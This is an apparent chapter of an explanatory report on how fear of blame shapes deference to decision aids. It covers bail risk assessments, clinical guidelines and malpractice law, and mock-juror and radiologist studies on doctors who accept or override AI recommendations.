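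Albright uses the lower cutoff to estimate how often judges had heard the risk level when it was still optional. The recommendation is the same on both sides of this cutoff, so the gap between them should reflect the risk level alone. Before the law, this gap was 80 percent as large as afterwards, and Albright infers that judges had used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. In the other 20 percent, the law introduced the level and the recommendation together. She calculates that the newly introduced levels could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, which leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation, a rise of 30 to 40 percent.

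Albright has less than three months of data from before the law, so her estimates of the earlier gaps are noisy. But she finds a similar pattern among people charged with a misdemeanour who had a score of zero. A judge doesn't need a label to see that such a defendant is low-risk, yet the share of this group given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 percent.

After the law, judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where it recommended against doing so. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have been 37 percentage points higher if judges had always followed the recommendation.

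### Were Kentucky's judges avoiding blame?

Albright's explanation is that a lenient recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended the release. In the threshold model, a mistake has worse consequences for the decision-maker when it goes against advice, and Albright adds that the consequences are milder when it follows advice.

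Suppose a judge in her model counts detaining someone as a loss of 1 and a failed release as a loss of 10, and half of the people for whom the judge sets money bail can't pay. The judge sets money bail whenever she thinks the chance of misconduct is above 5 percent. If a lenient recommendation halves her loss from a failed release, that threshold rises to 10 percent. She now grants lenient bail to everyone whose chance of misconduct she puts between 5 and 10 percent, although she considers them as risky as before.

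Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal, and none of it comes from Kentucky. Judges in New York City reportedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal over the low bail of a man who went on to commit a lethal crime. Critics complained in part that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

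The Kentucky judges may have had other reasons to follow the recommendations. The recommendations came from a statute, and some judges may have felt a duty to follow the legislature's wishes whether or not anyone would blame them for doing otherwise. Others may have learned something about risk from the recommendation. "Moderate" doesn't tell a judge how likely misconduct is, so when legislators recommend releasing moderate-risk defendants, she may infer that the risk is lower than she had thought. Such an inference can't easily explain the change for defendants with a score of zero, about whom judges should have had little doubt, but a sense of duty could.

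A stronger test would compare judges who had more to lose from a failed release, such as those close to an election, with judges who had less to lose. If the recommendation works by reducing blame, it should have a larger effect on the first group. If judges follow it out of a sense of duty, there is no reason to expect this difference.

Judges may also be wrong about whom the public blames. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked more than 2,700 Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Compared with a judge who had no advice, respondents placed about 9 percent more blame on one who followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation and about 6 percent more on one who overrode a recommendation of prison. The two increases didn't differ significantly,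 and neither the algorithm's advice nor the judge's response to it affected blame significantly in a later sample. The scenarios also had no effect on whether people would vote for the judge. Following the algorithm therefore gave the judge no protection, and some respondents seem to have seen it as a failure to use his own judgment. But respondents read a neutral summary, whereas a real judge may face hostile headlines and a rival's campaign. Even if judges overestimate the danger, their decisions will depend on the blame they expect.

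### When judges override the algorithm

Fear of blame might be useful if it stops judges from making bad overrides. The 2023 study by Angelova and colleagues, which covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, gives some support to this idea. Each defendant receives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for a new arrest automatically produces a recommendation to detain, which happened in about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

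A judge may override the system's recommendation because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers do, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if she had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

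This is difficult because nobody knows what the people she jailed would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The economists compared misconduct under stricter and more lenient judges, and estimated how much there would be if judges released everyone below a given score.

By this measure, the judges' discretion increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, although they overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey about setting money bail, these judges put more weight on a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances,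 while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

A ban on overrides would probably have reduced misconduct in this city without jailing more people. The algorithm recommended releasing about 84 percent of defendants, and the judges released 83 percent. But a ban would also have stopped the best judges from using what they knew. Letting only those judges override would be difficult because the court would struggle to identify them. Angelova and colleagues' estimates are generally too imprecise to assess individual judges, and counting overrides doesn't help because good and bad judges override about equally often. The researchers argue that no single oversight policy suits every decision-maker. Among other things, they suggest teaching judges which facts outside the score are worth considering, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail.

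Fear of blame is also a poor substitute for a ban on overrides, because it discourages only some of them. To match the algorithm without detaining more people overall, judges would have to follow both kinds of recommendation more often, those to detain and those to release. Voters who hear only about failed releases give judges a reason to follow recommendations to detain. That may help explain why misconduct hardly changed before the election, even though judges followed those recommendations more often. Even a skilled judge with good grounds to think a high-risk defendant is safe to release will face the same headlines as a careless one if she turns out to be wrong.

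## Clinical guidelines as legal protection

In a malpractice trial, a doctor has to justify a single decision, often years later, to jurors who know how it turned out. The patient's lawyer must show that the doctor fell short of the standard of care, meaning the reasonable care that the law requires, and that this failure caused an injury. American courts usually establish the standard case by case from the testimony of expert witnesses, according to *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The experts largely describe what doctors customarily do. A doctor treating a patient therefore can't know exactly which standard she will have to meet if he sues.

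This uncertainty encourages defensive medicine, in which doctors change how they practise mainly to prevent lawsuits or to have a good defence against them. They may order extra tests, keep more detailed records or turn away high-risk patients. GAO cites an American Medical Association estimate that defensive medicine cost $15 billion in 1989, but says the effect cannot be quantified, because fear of a lawsuit may be only one of several reasons for ordering a test.

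A clinical guideline is a simple decision aid that sets out in writing how to treat a type of patient. Most guidelines are only recommendations, but a doctor who has read one can better predict the standard of care, because an expert witness may later compare her notes with the guideline. It gives her a good idea of what her audience wants, and the social contingency model predicts that people conform when they know this.

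### Shield and weapon

A doctor can defend herself by showing that she followed a guideline and so met the standard of care, but a patient's lawyer can also use the guideline against her by showing that she departed from it. Courts in every US state let expert witnesses discuss guidelines, according to *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016), a review for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

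Some states have gone further and passed "safe harbour" laws, which give special weight to compliance with approved guidelines. In the strongest version, a doctor who followed an applicable guideline has met the standard of care, and the patient can only argue that the guideline didn't apply to their case. A weaker version also lets the patient argue that the guideline doesn't reflect reasonable practice. Mello and Kachalia think blanket immunity is unworkable, because someone always has to decide whether the guideline fitted the patient.

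The threshold formula from McLaughlin and Spiess's model shows how the two uses differ. With the same costs as before (1 for a needless test and 4 for a missed disease), the doctor skips the test when the risk is 20 percent or lower. If the threat of a lawsuit adds 5 to her own cost of missing a disease, she skips it only when the risk is 10 percent or lower.

If a guideline says the test is unnecessary and fully protects the doctor from a lawsuit, her limit returns to 20 percent because she no longer has a reason to practice defensive medicine. But if a guideline recommends the test and a patient's lawyer can use it against her, raising the extra cost from 5 to 10, her limit falls to about 7 percent and she orders even more unnecessary tests.

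Legal protection can also be too strong. If following the guideline reduced the doctor's loss from a missed disease to only 2, because nobody would blame her, she would skip the test whenever the risk of disease was 33 percent or less. Some of her patients would then go without a test that she thought was medically worthwhile.

### A doctor who followed the national guidance

A guideline protects a doctor only if the people judging the doctor accept it as the standard. In July 1999, Daniel Merenstein, a doctor in his final year of training in Virginia, examined a 53-year-old man. He explained the risks and benefits of screening for prostate cancer with a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test and recorded the conversation in the man's chart. The man didn't have the test. Another doctor later ordered one without discussing it with him, and the result led to a diagnosis of incurable cancer.

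National medical bodies, including the American Cancer Society and the American Urological Association, recommended roughly the conversation that Merenstein had recorded. PSA screening can do more harm than good, so they wanted doctors and patients to decide together. When the patient sued, Merenstein expected an argument about whether the conversation had taken place. But according to *Winners and Losers* (Merenstein, 2004), the patient's lawyer argued that Merenstein should simply have ordered the test without any conversation.

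Four physicians testified that they tested men over 50 without first discussing the test with them. Merenstein found this argument convincing, because he thought more than half of doctors probably did the same. The defence called national experts to explain the case against routine testing. In June 2003 the jury cleared Merenstein but found his residency programme liable for $1 million.

Merenstein had followed the national guidelines, and the jurors heard about them. But they also heard that ordinary doctors in Virginia ordered the test, and the legal standard was what ordinary doctors did. A doctor who expected to face this jury would have found ordering the test easier to defend than following the guidelines. Whether a choice was defensible depended on the standard the audience would apply, and a published guideline might not be that standard.

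This is a defendant's account of a single case. Merenstein believes the jurors wanted to send a message against evidence-based medicine, which the patient's lawyer had attacked in his closing argument. They may also have wanted to compensate a man with incurable cancer, and a residency programme can pay more easily than a young doctor.

In the year before the trial, the lawsuit led Merenstein to practise defensive medicine, which took him away from the guideline. He had started to see his patients as possible plaintiffs. He stopped discussing the risks and benefits of prostate screening, ordered more laboratory tests and scans, and referred more patients to other doctors.

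His former colleagues seem to have changed much less. Researchers happened to be running a trial of educational materials about prostate screening at the practice where he had trained. Krist, Woolf and Johnson (2007), in *How Physicians Approach Prostate Cancer Screening Before and After Losing a Lawsuit*, compared questionnaires from 180 patients seen before the whole practice knew about the lawsuit with those from 165 patients seen after Merenstein published his account.

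| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who said they had substantial control over the decision | 91% | 90% |
| Average time spent discussing screening | 5.4 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| Physicians who said they alone had made the decision | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| Patients who received a PSA test | 84% | 90% |

The first two differences were not statistically significant, but the last two were. The rise in testing is consistent with a fear of lawsuits, especially since testing did not rise nationally among men over 40 in the same period. But Krist and colleagues had no comparison practice and could not establish the cause. They also note that their questionnaires could have missed a subtle bias in how doctors presented the choice. With 84 percent of patients already getting the test, there was little room for a larger rise.

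Krist and colleagues also cite an experiment by Glassman and colleagues, in which doctors decided what to do for hypothetical patients. Those who had been through a lawsuit did not order more unnecessary tests than the others. Merenstein's reaction may be unusual, or fear of lawsuits may affect doctors equally whether or not they have been through one.

### When states changed the standard

Jurors in Virginia compared a doctor with other doctors in Virginia. If the standards doctors expect to be judged by influence how they practise, they should practise differently when the law compares them with a different group. Frakes (2013) tested this in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, using states that replaced local standards with national ones.

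The older "locality rule" required doctors to follow the practices of local physicians. Frakes explains in an appendix that it also required patients to find local physicians to testify about those practices, and these physicians might be unwilling to testify against their peers. A national-standard rule instead holds doctors to the practices of physicians across the country.

Frakes compared how often doctors in each state used various treatments and diagnostic procedures with the national rates. After a state adopted a national standard, the gap between its rates and the national rates shrank by 30 to 50 percent. For example, if doctors in a state had performed a procedure on 30 in every 100 eligible patients when the national rate was 20, the state's rate would fall to between 25 and 27.

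This is a large effect for a change in legal wording. The finding also comes closer than most malpractice research to isolating the influence of the audience's expectations. Unlike a cap on damages, which limits how much a lawsuit can cost, a national standard changes which conduct the jury will compare with the doctor's.

The reform may also have increased the threat of lawsuits, since patients no longer needed a local witness. But a greater threat alone should increase testing everywhere, which would narrow the gap in states with low rates and widen it in states with high ones. It therefore doesn't easily explain a general convergence.

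*Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes et al., 2015) found a similar pattern in surgery. County surgery rates moved towards the national rate after states adopted national standards, and the effect was stronger in rural counties.

Some of this convergence may have come from changes in which doctors practised where. *The Impact of National Medical Liability Standards on Local Access* reports that in regions with relatively few surgical specialists, the specialists' share of all physicians rose after the reform, while the total number of physicians did not change. A region can perform more surgery because it has attracted more surgeons, even if no individual doctor practises differently.

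Treatment rates also don't reveal doctors' motives. Some doctors may have followed national practice for legal safety while still preferring their local habits. Others may have read up on national practice because the law had made it relevant, and decided it was better. Only the first group resembles people who defer defensively. Frakes's results show that conduct follows the expected standard, but not how many doctors acted against their own judgment.

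### Maine's protected guidelines

National standards still depended on custom, which Maine tried to replace with written rules. In 1990 its legislature set up a project that turned about 20 guidelines into state law, covering anaesthesia, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology. From January 1992, participating doctors could cite compliance with a guideline as a defence without needing an expert witness to explain it. The Maine Legislature's *House Amendment to S.P. 782, L.D. 2023* also gave this defence to a doctor's employer. A similar law covering prostate screening might have protected Merenstein's residency programme.

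Maine's law was meant to reduce defensive medicine. Emergency doctors, for example, routinely X-rayed the necks of people who arrived on a backboard after a car crash. Studies had shown that a conscious patient with no neck pain or neurological signs was extremely unlikely to have a fracture. The guideline specified when doctors could skip the X-ray, and they were offered legal protection if they did so in those cases.

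Mello and Kachalia report participation rates among doctors from 58 percent in anaesthesiology to 90 percent in obstetrics and gynaecology. Five years into the project, however, insurers had reported only one claim in which a participating doctor invoked a guideline as a defence, and the project expired around 2000 without a court testing the defence.

One reason is that the guidelines covered only an estimated 3 to 4 percent of medical practice in the state. Claims against any individual doctor are also rare. Doctors who stayed out of the project told GAO that they didn't believe the guidelines would shield them, and a leading malpractice insurer raised the same doubt in a letter to its members. Defence lawyers worried that jurors would think less of a doctor who seemed to practise from a checklist than of one who seemed to exercise careful judgment. The lawyers were predicting how an audience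 would react, much as Almog's workers did when they switched less often to the AI's answer.

Legal protection can change doctors' behaviour even if it is never used in court, because a doctor who trusts it may stop ordering needless X-rays. GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) concluded that there was too little data to determine any effect on defensive medicine. The state's main insurer held its claims in six incompatible systems, and doctors recorded diagnoses and procedures inconsistently. Maine's insurance superintendent had predicted savings of 0.5 percent on malpractice premiums, but his bureau later couldn't determine whether the project had changed premiums.

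Programmes in other states produced little more evidence. For four years from 1994, Florida let doctors cite compliance with guidelines on caesarean sections in their defence, but as of January 1998 evaluators knew of no case in which a doctor had done so. Minnesota made compliance with approved guidelines an absolute defence in 1992 and later let the programme lapse. By 2016 only Kentucky still had a formal safe harbour, and it covered only care for workplace injuries.

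### Why a safe harbour may change little

Researchers in Oregon reviewed 907 malpractice claims closed between 2002 and 2009 to see how a safe harbour would have affected them. According to AHRQ, the federal agency that funded the study, an existing guideline applied in only 133 of the claims. Mello and Kachalia report that a safe harbour would have changed payments in the defendant's favour in less than 1 percent of the claims. If patients could also have used the guidelines against defendants, about 1.6 percent of the unpaid claims might have led to payment.

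These numbers were small mainly because coverage was narrow, as was probably the case in Maine. But doctors who had followed an applicable guideline also tended to win without a safe harbour, so a special law could add little protection. Merenstein's case seems to have been an exception, perhaps because local custom so clearly contradicted the guideline.

The study's estimate covers only how past claims would have ended. It can't show how doctors would have treated patients if they had known about the protection in advance, so the Oregon team surveyed more than 2,000 healthcare providers. Seventy-two percent of respondents agreed that a safe harbour would reduce the influence of liability on their clinical decisions, and 82 percent agreed that it would make them follow guidelines more.

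This suggests that legal protection matters to clinicians, although people are not always good at predicting their own behaviour. The clinicians may also have exaggerated, since they would benefit from the reform. And the answers don't show which doctors would give up defensive medicine because they felt free to follow a guideline they already agreed with, and which would start to defer defensively by following a guideline against their own judgment.

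Mello and Kachalia expect a safe harbour's effect on defensive medicine to depend on whether doctors know about it, how clear its guidelines are and whether doctors already follow them. Maine's project drew attention from the specialties involved, so lack of awareness is a less convincing explanation there than narrow coverage and distrust.

### When following the guideline helps patients

Doctors who follow guidelines for legal reasons may still treat their patients better. Reviewers in the Oregon study judged that following guidelines would have prevented the harm that led to about 5 percent of the 907 claims. Merenstein complains that the law protects doctors who are slow to adopt proven treatments, since the slow majority sets the standard. If fear of a lawsuit made these doctors read the guidelines, their patients would probably benefit.

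Some evidence suggests that stricter standards improve care. Frakes and Jena found that malpractice pressure as such has a limited effect on the quality of care, but that changing the clinical standard may have a larger one. According to Insurance Journal's (2014) summary of their study, quality improved where the move to a national standard raised expectations and did not fall where it lowered them. The absence of a decline suggests that doctors don't simply reduce their care to the legal minimum. Many presumably kept giving good care because they thought it was right, or because their colleagues expected it.

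Closer adherence to guidelines becomes harmful when a doctor follows one despite good evidence that it doesn't suit her patient. For example, a crash victim may meet every condition for skipping the neck X-ray but hold his head in a way that worries the doctor. Treatment rates and malpractice claims can't show how often doctors face this conflict or what they do about it.

### What carries over to automated advice

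Frakes's results make it plausible that clinicians would use a decision aid more if the law came to expect it, which could happen without the law mentioning the aid. Where experts define the standard of care by custom, an aid's advice gains legal force once most doctors follow it, because overriding it then departs from common practice. Doctors who follow the aid to protect themselves legally would also strengthen the custom that protects them.

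Merenstein's case suggests that following a decision aid may also be hard to defend if jurors hear that most doctors ignore it, even if a hospital or software company endorses it. Researchers need to test separately how jurors judge doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice, partly because jurors may trust a medical society's guideline more than they trust software.

Guidelines also differ from automated advice, so generalising from one to the other is risky. A guideline addresses a type of patient, and a doctor can usually read it and the evidence for it before she meets anyone it applies to. An aid may produce a recommendation for one patient in seconds, without giving its reasons. Lawyers can dispute whether a guideline covered a particular patient, but an aid's recommendation may appear in that patient's chart, along with a record that the doctor rejected it.

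The weak results from Maine and Oregon may underestimate how much legal protection would affect doctors' reliance on automated advice. Guidelines applied to only about 15 percent of the Oregon claims, so in most cases doctors had no guideline to follow or reject. A system that scores every patient on a ward would give doctors advice in far more cases.

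## Doctors, liability and AI recommendations

A doctor who disagrees with an AI can face a lawsuit whichever way she decides. The patient's lawyer can ask why she let a machine decide if she accepts advice that turns out to be wrong, or why she ignored a warning if she rejects advice that turns out to be right.

### The law so far

*Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* (Rowland, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2022) summarises a framework by the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen. The framework predicts that a doctor risks liability if a patient is harmed because she rejected correct advice to give standard care or accepted incorrect advice to depart from it. In both cases she has given nonstandard care. If she gives standard care she should be safe, even when the AI correctly recommended something else. Under this framework, a doctor who wants legal protection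 should give standard care whether or not the AI recommends it. Rowland and colleagues call the framework speculative until courts have decided more cases.

Courts have so far decided few cases on doctors' liability when they use AI recommendations. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a transitional period in which using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. A doctor who follows an incorrect recommendation may be liable for a misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information.

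In a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez, Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, the body that deals with negligence claims against England's public health service, has begun to see some in which AI may have played a part. Sokol also reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. This information is second-hand, and a claim is only an allegation. The claims might concern doctors who trusted an AI too much or doctors who overrode one, and they won't clarify the law unless a court rules on them.

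European regulation won't settle the matter soon either. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for most AI-enabled medical devices by a year, to August 2028. The Act requires human oversight, but Sánchez points out that someone can satisfy a "human in the loop" requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

### What doctors expect

Doctors worry about both kinds of mistake. Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors from one American health system about hypothetical AI tools, including one that identified patients at risk of suicide. A family doctor imagined talking to a flagged patient, judging that he wasn't acutely suicidal, and then learning that he had killed himself. The doctor worried about being held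 liable because the tool had flagged the patient.

One psychiatrist imagined the opposite mistake, in which a colleague trusts the system and the patient dies. He thought the colleague would still be at fault, because doctors are supposed to oversee the system. Another psychiatrist asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

When patients resist further tests, one family doctor likes to show them that the AI's result is also cause for concern, so that they don't think the tests are only his idea. For him, the AI's agreement makes a decision easier to defend to patients, well before any lawsuit.

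How responsible a doctor feels may depend on whether she is free to reject the AI's advice. Huang, George and colleagues (2023), in *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, interviewed 30 physicians in India and 15 in Singapore about AI advice on antibiotics. Most thought doctors would be legally responsible because they make the final decision. Others thought the hospital should share responsibility if it made the tool mandatory. If they are right, a mandatory tool could give doctors some legal protection when they follow it. Several physicians also worried that a mandate would encourage over-reliance.

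According to *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent of respondents to a European Society of Radiology survey expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for bad outcomes from AI, and another 41 percent favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

### Mock jurors and a chemotherapy dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment on how jurors might judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. In March 2020, 2,000 American adults each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either a standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether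 a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

The researchers compared four models of how people might judge the doctor:

- Under the "follow AI" model, a doctor is safer if she does what the AI recommends, whether or not this is standard care.
- Under the "follow standard care" model, she is safer if she gives the standard dose, whatever the AI recommends. This is close to Price, Gerke and Cohen's prediction.
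- Under the "follow both" model, each factor helps. She is safest when the AI recommends standard care and she accepts, and least safe when she rejects such advice. If the AI recommends nonstandard care, the two factors conflict and neither choice is clearly safer.
- Under the "discretionary" model, neither factor matters much, because people leave the decision to the doctor.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side. The table gives the average ratings in both studies.

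| Doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejects nonstandard advice | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Accepts nonstandard advice | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects standard advice | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

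(The published article gives the physicians' third rating as 60.07, which is clearly a misprint for 6.07 on a seven-point scale.)

Both teams conclude that "follow both" fits best. The 2020 results show why. Doctors scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. So the AI's recommendation influenced people more than custom did.

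Tobia and colleagues also considered whether the averages combined two groups, one concerned only with whether the doctor followed the AI and the other only with whether the doctor provided standard care. If so, the ratings should have clustered at two points when the AI's advice departed from standard care, but they didn't.

In 2023, the benefit of agreeing with the AI was 0.42 points among American adults, about a third of its earlier size. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but the two studies also recruited participants through different companies and worded the question differently, which could also explain the drop. Among the German adults, the benefit averaged about 0.2 points.

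The German physicians gave higher ratings overall and seemed to care more about the AI's advice than about custom. They considered accepting the unusual dose just as reasonable as accepting the standard one. If court-appointed experts think the same way, a German doctor has little legal reason to fear accepting unusual advice. But these physicians came from four academic hospitals and may have less specialist and courtroom experience than those experts.

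When Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent, they mean that the difference was less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the American adults. The choice could still make a difference within that limit. The largest difference between any two averages in the American sample was 0.71 points, which is below the threshold. In the 2020 study, people rated accepting the unusual dose significantly higher than rejecting it, but the difference was small enough to pass the equivalence test.

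These ratings also apply only once a patient has been harmed. A doctor's legal risk is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of being found liable if harm occurs. Suppose a doctor expects jurors to find her liable for 30 percent of harmful outcomes if she followed the AI and 60 percent if she overrode it. She believes following it has a 10 percent chance of harming her patient and overriding it a 6 percent chance. Her legal risk is then 3 percent if she follows the AI and 3.6 percent if she overrides it. To protect herself, she would follow the AI even though she thinks its treatment is more likely to harm the patient. If the AI's treatment were more than twice as likely to cause harm as her own, overriding it would be safer for both her and the patient.

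### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

Unlike a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose, a radiologist usually has to decide whether an abnormality is present. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, a radiologist failed to detect bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Some participants read that an AI had also missed the bleeding, others read that the AI had found it, and a control group read nothing about AI.

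Without an AI, just over 56 percent sided with the patient. The share fell to 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed and rose to nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it. Disagreeing with the AI therefore hurt the radiologist much more than agreeing with it helped.

Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" and thinks it may arise because people assume AI is always right. In cases where the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from one half to one third when they learned how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong. Bernstein says information about errors also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted the AI.

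Jurors may have penalized the radiologist partly for missing a visible bleed, rather than for disobeying the AI. If an AI detected the bleed, it was probably visible on the scan, and a careful radiologist should perhaps have seen it. Jurors who reasoned this way might have reacted similarly if a second radiologist had found the bleed. The experiment didn't test that, so we can't tell how much of the penalty is specific to AI.

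The experiment also covered only missed abnormalities. No participant judged a radiologist who followed a false alarm and ordered a needless scan, and patients rarely have much reason to sue over one. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's expectation that people have more to fear from ignoring an aid's warnings than from ignoring its reassurances. A radiologist who orders follow-up when the AI flags a scan is protected from a claim that he missed something. But if he agrees with the AI that a scan is normal and both are wrong, he still has a 50 percent chance of losing, at least before these mock jurors, so the psychiatrist who expected to be blamed for trusting a machine was partly right.

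The radiologist's procedure also affected how jurors judged him. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up study from March 2026 with 282 mock jurors. In both versions of the case, the AI flagged the brain scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleed. Nearly 75 percent of participants said he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent when he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

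The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants were giving the radiologist credit for how he read the scan. A second look may deserve some credit, but a radiologist could also glance at the scan again just to have a second look on record. Reading every scan twice also takes time. AJMC (2026) notes that it's unknown whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

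Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients unnecessary tests and anxiety. This is plausible, but Sánchez classifies the claim that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis. The mock jurors' verdicts show that radiologists have a reason to defer to AI, but they don't measure how many radiologists do so.

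### Radiologists whose AI results went on file

An earlier experiment did look at radiologists' own decisions. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to examine the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. For each one, they decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

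The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In each of the others, they saw results that supposedly came from a different AI program, but the researchers had made up the results and used the same ones every time. The results were wrong for 12 X-rays, with four cancers labeled normal and eight healthy patients labeled abnormal. In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would not be saved in the patient's file. In another, they said the results would be saved. They said the same in the final session, where a box also marked the suspicious area on every X-ray the AI labeled abnormal.

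The table shows the error rates for the X-rays the AI got wrong. Bernstein and colleagues left out one radiologist, who suspected the real purpose of the study and hadn't noticed whether the results were being kept.

| Error | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept | AI result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer after the AI called it normal | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
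| Needless follow-up after the AI called the X-ray abnormal | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

The radiologists made more errors when the AI's results went on file. If the record had made them more vigilant, they should have caught more of the AI's mistakes. Needless follow-ups rose from 80.5 to 86.0 percent, a statistically significant increase. Missed cancers also rose, from 26.7 to 33.0 percent, but that increase was not statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with an AI feels like the safe option when its result is on record, but they didn't measure what the radiologists were thinking.

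The increase in needless follow-ups could also reflect general caution, since a radiologist who fears a lawsuit may order more scans whatever the AI reports. Missed cancers are a better test of deference, because caution should reduce them while deference should increase them when the AI wrongly reports a normal X-ray. Missed cancers did increase in such cases, but this is the result that could easily be due to chance.

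These percentages are based on very few readings. Five radiologists each read eight false alarms, so the increase in needless follow-ups is roughly two readings out of 40. The increase in missed cancers is about one reading out of 20. All the radiologists worked at one site and co-authored the paper.

Wrong AI advice caused most of the harm even when the radiologists expected it to be deleted. In that case, it raised needless follow-ups by 29 percentage points and missed cancers by 24. Keeping the advice on record added only about 6 points to each. This suggests that the radiologists followed the AI mostly because they believed it or searched less carefully, and less to protect themselves.

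That comparison may understate how much radiologists protect themselves at work, since nobody could sue over these X-rays. Bernstein and colleagues expect larger effects in real clinics for this reason, and they may be right. But radiologists in a clinic also have real patients to protect, which could make them check more carefully. The radiologists in the experiment had been told that two of the researchers would compare their performance with that of their colleagues, so they had an audience in every session, and the record added a possible future one.

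One response would be to delete the AI's results, which *Radiologist burnout* reports some institutions keep permanently. This would remove the evidence of disagreement that worries doctors, but it would also make it harder for a hospital to discover that its AI keeps making the same mistake, or for an injured patient to prove what the doctor knew. The box is less drastic. Radiologists missed fewer cancers with the box even though the results were kept, perhaps because it saved them effort that they could spend on the other X-rays. However, the box always came in the last session, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

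### Colleagues may want something else

A doctor who follows the AI to satisfy a future jury may lose her coworkers' respect. In a 2025 vignette study by Yang and colleagues, physicians rated peers who relied on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, as less skilled. People in the Upwork experiment also marked workers down for relying on AI.

The German physicians in Tacconelli's study were also judging a peer, and they rated a doctor who accepted an AI's advice at least as favourably as one who rejected it. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The German physicians judged whether a colleague's decision was reasonable, and a decision can be reasonable without showing much skill. Their fictional colleague also used a tool that the hospital had adopted for everyone, which may look better than choosing on one's own to consult a chatbot.

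Colleagues also have more immediate influence than a jury. Huang and colleagues interviewed a junior doctor in Singapore who said that if a senior clinician doesn't want to follow an AI's recommendation, the junior has no choice but to go along, and that the junior doesn't carry the most legal responsibility. Senior physicians at a hospital in India said that if they used an AI tool themselves, they would encourage their juniors to use it.

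A doctor can sometimes satisfy both her colleagues and a jury by forming her own opinion before consulting the AI. Her colleagues can see that she has used her judgment, and the mock jurors in the 2026 study were more lenient towards a radiologist who did this. But when she still disagrees with the AI after a second look, she has to choose between the two audiences, and neither the juror studies nor the peer ratings show which she will put first.

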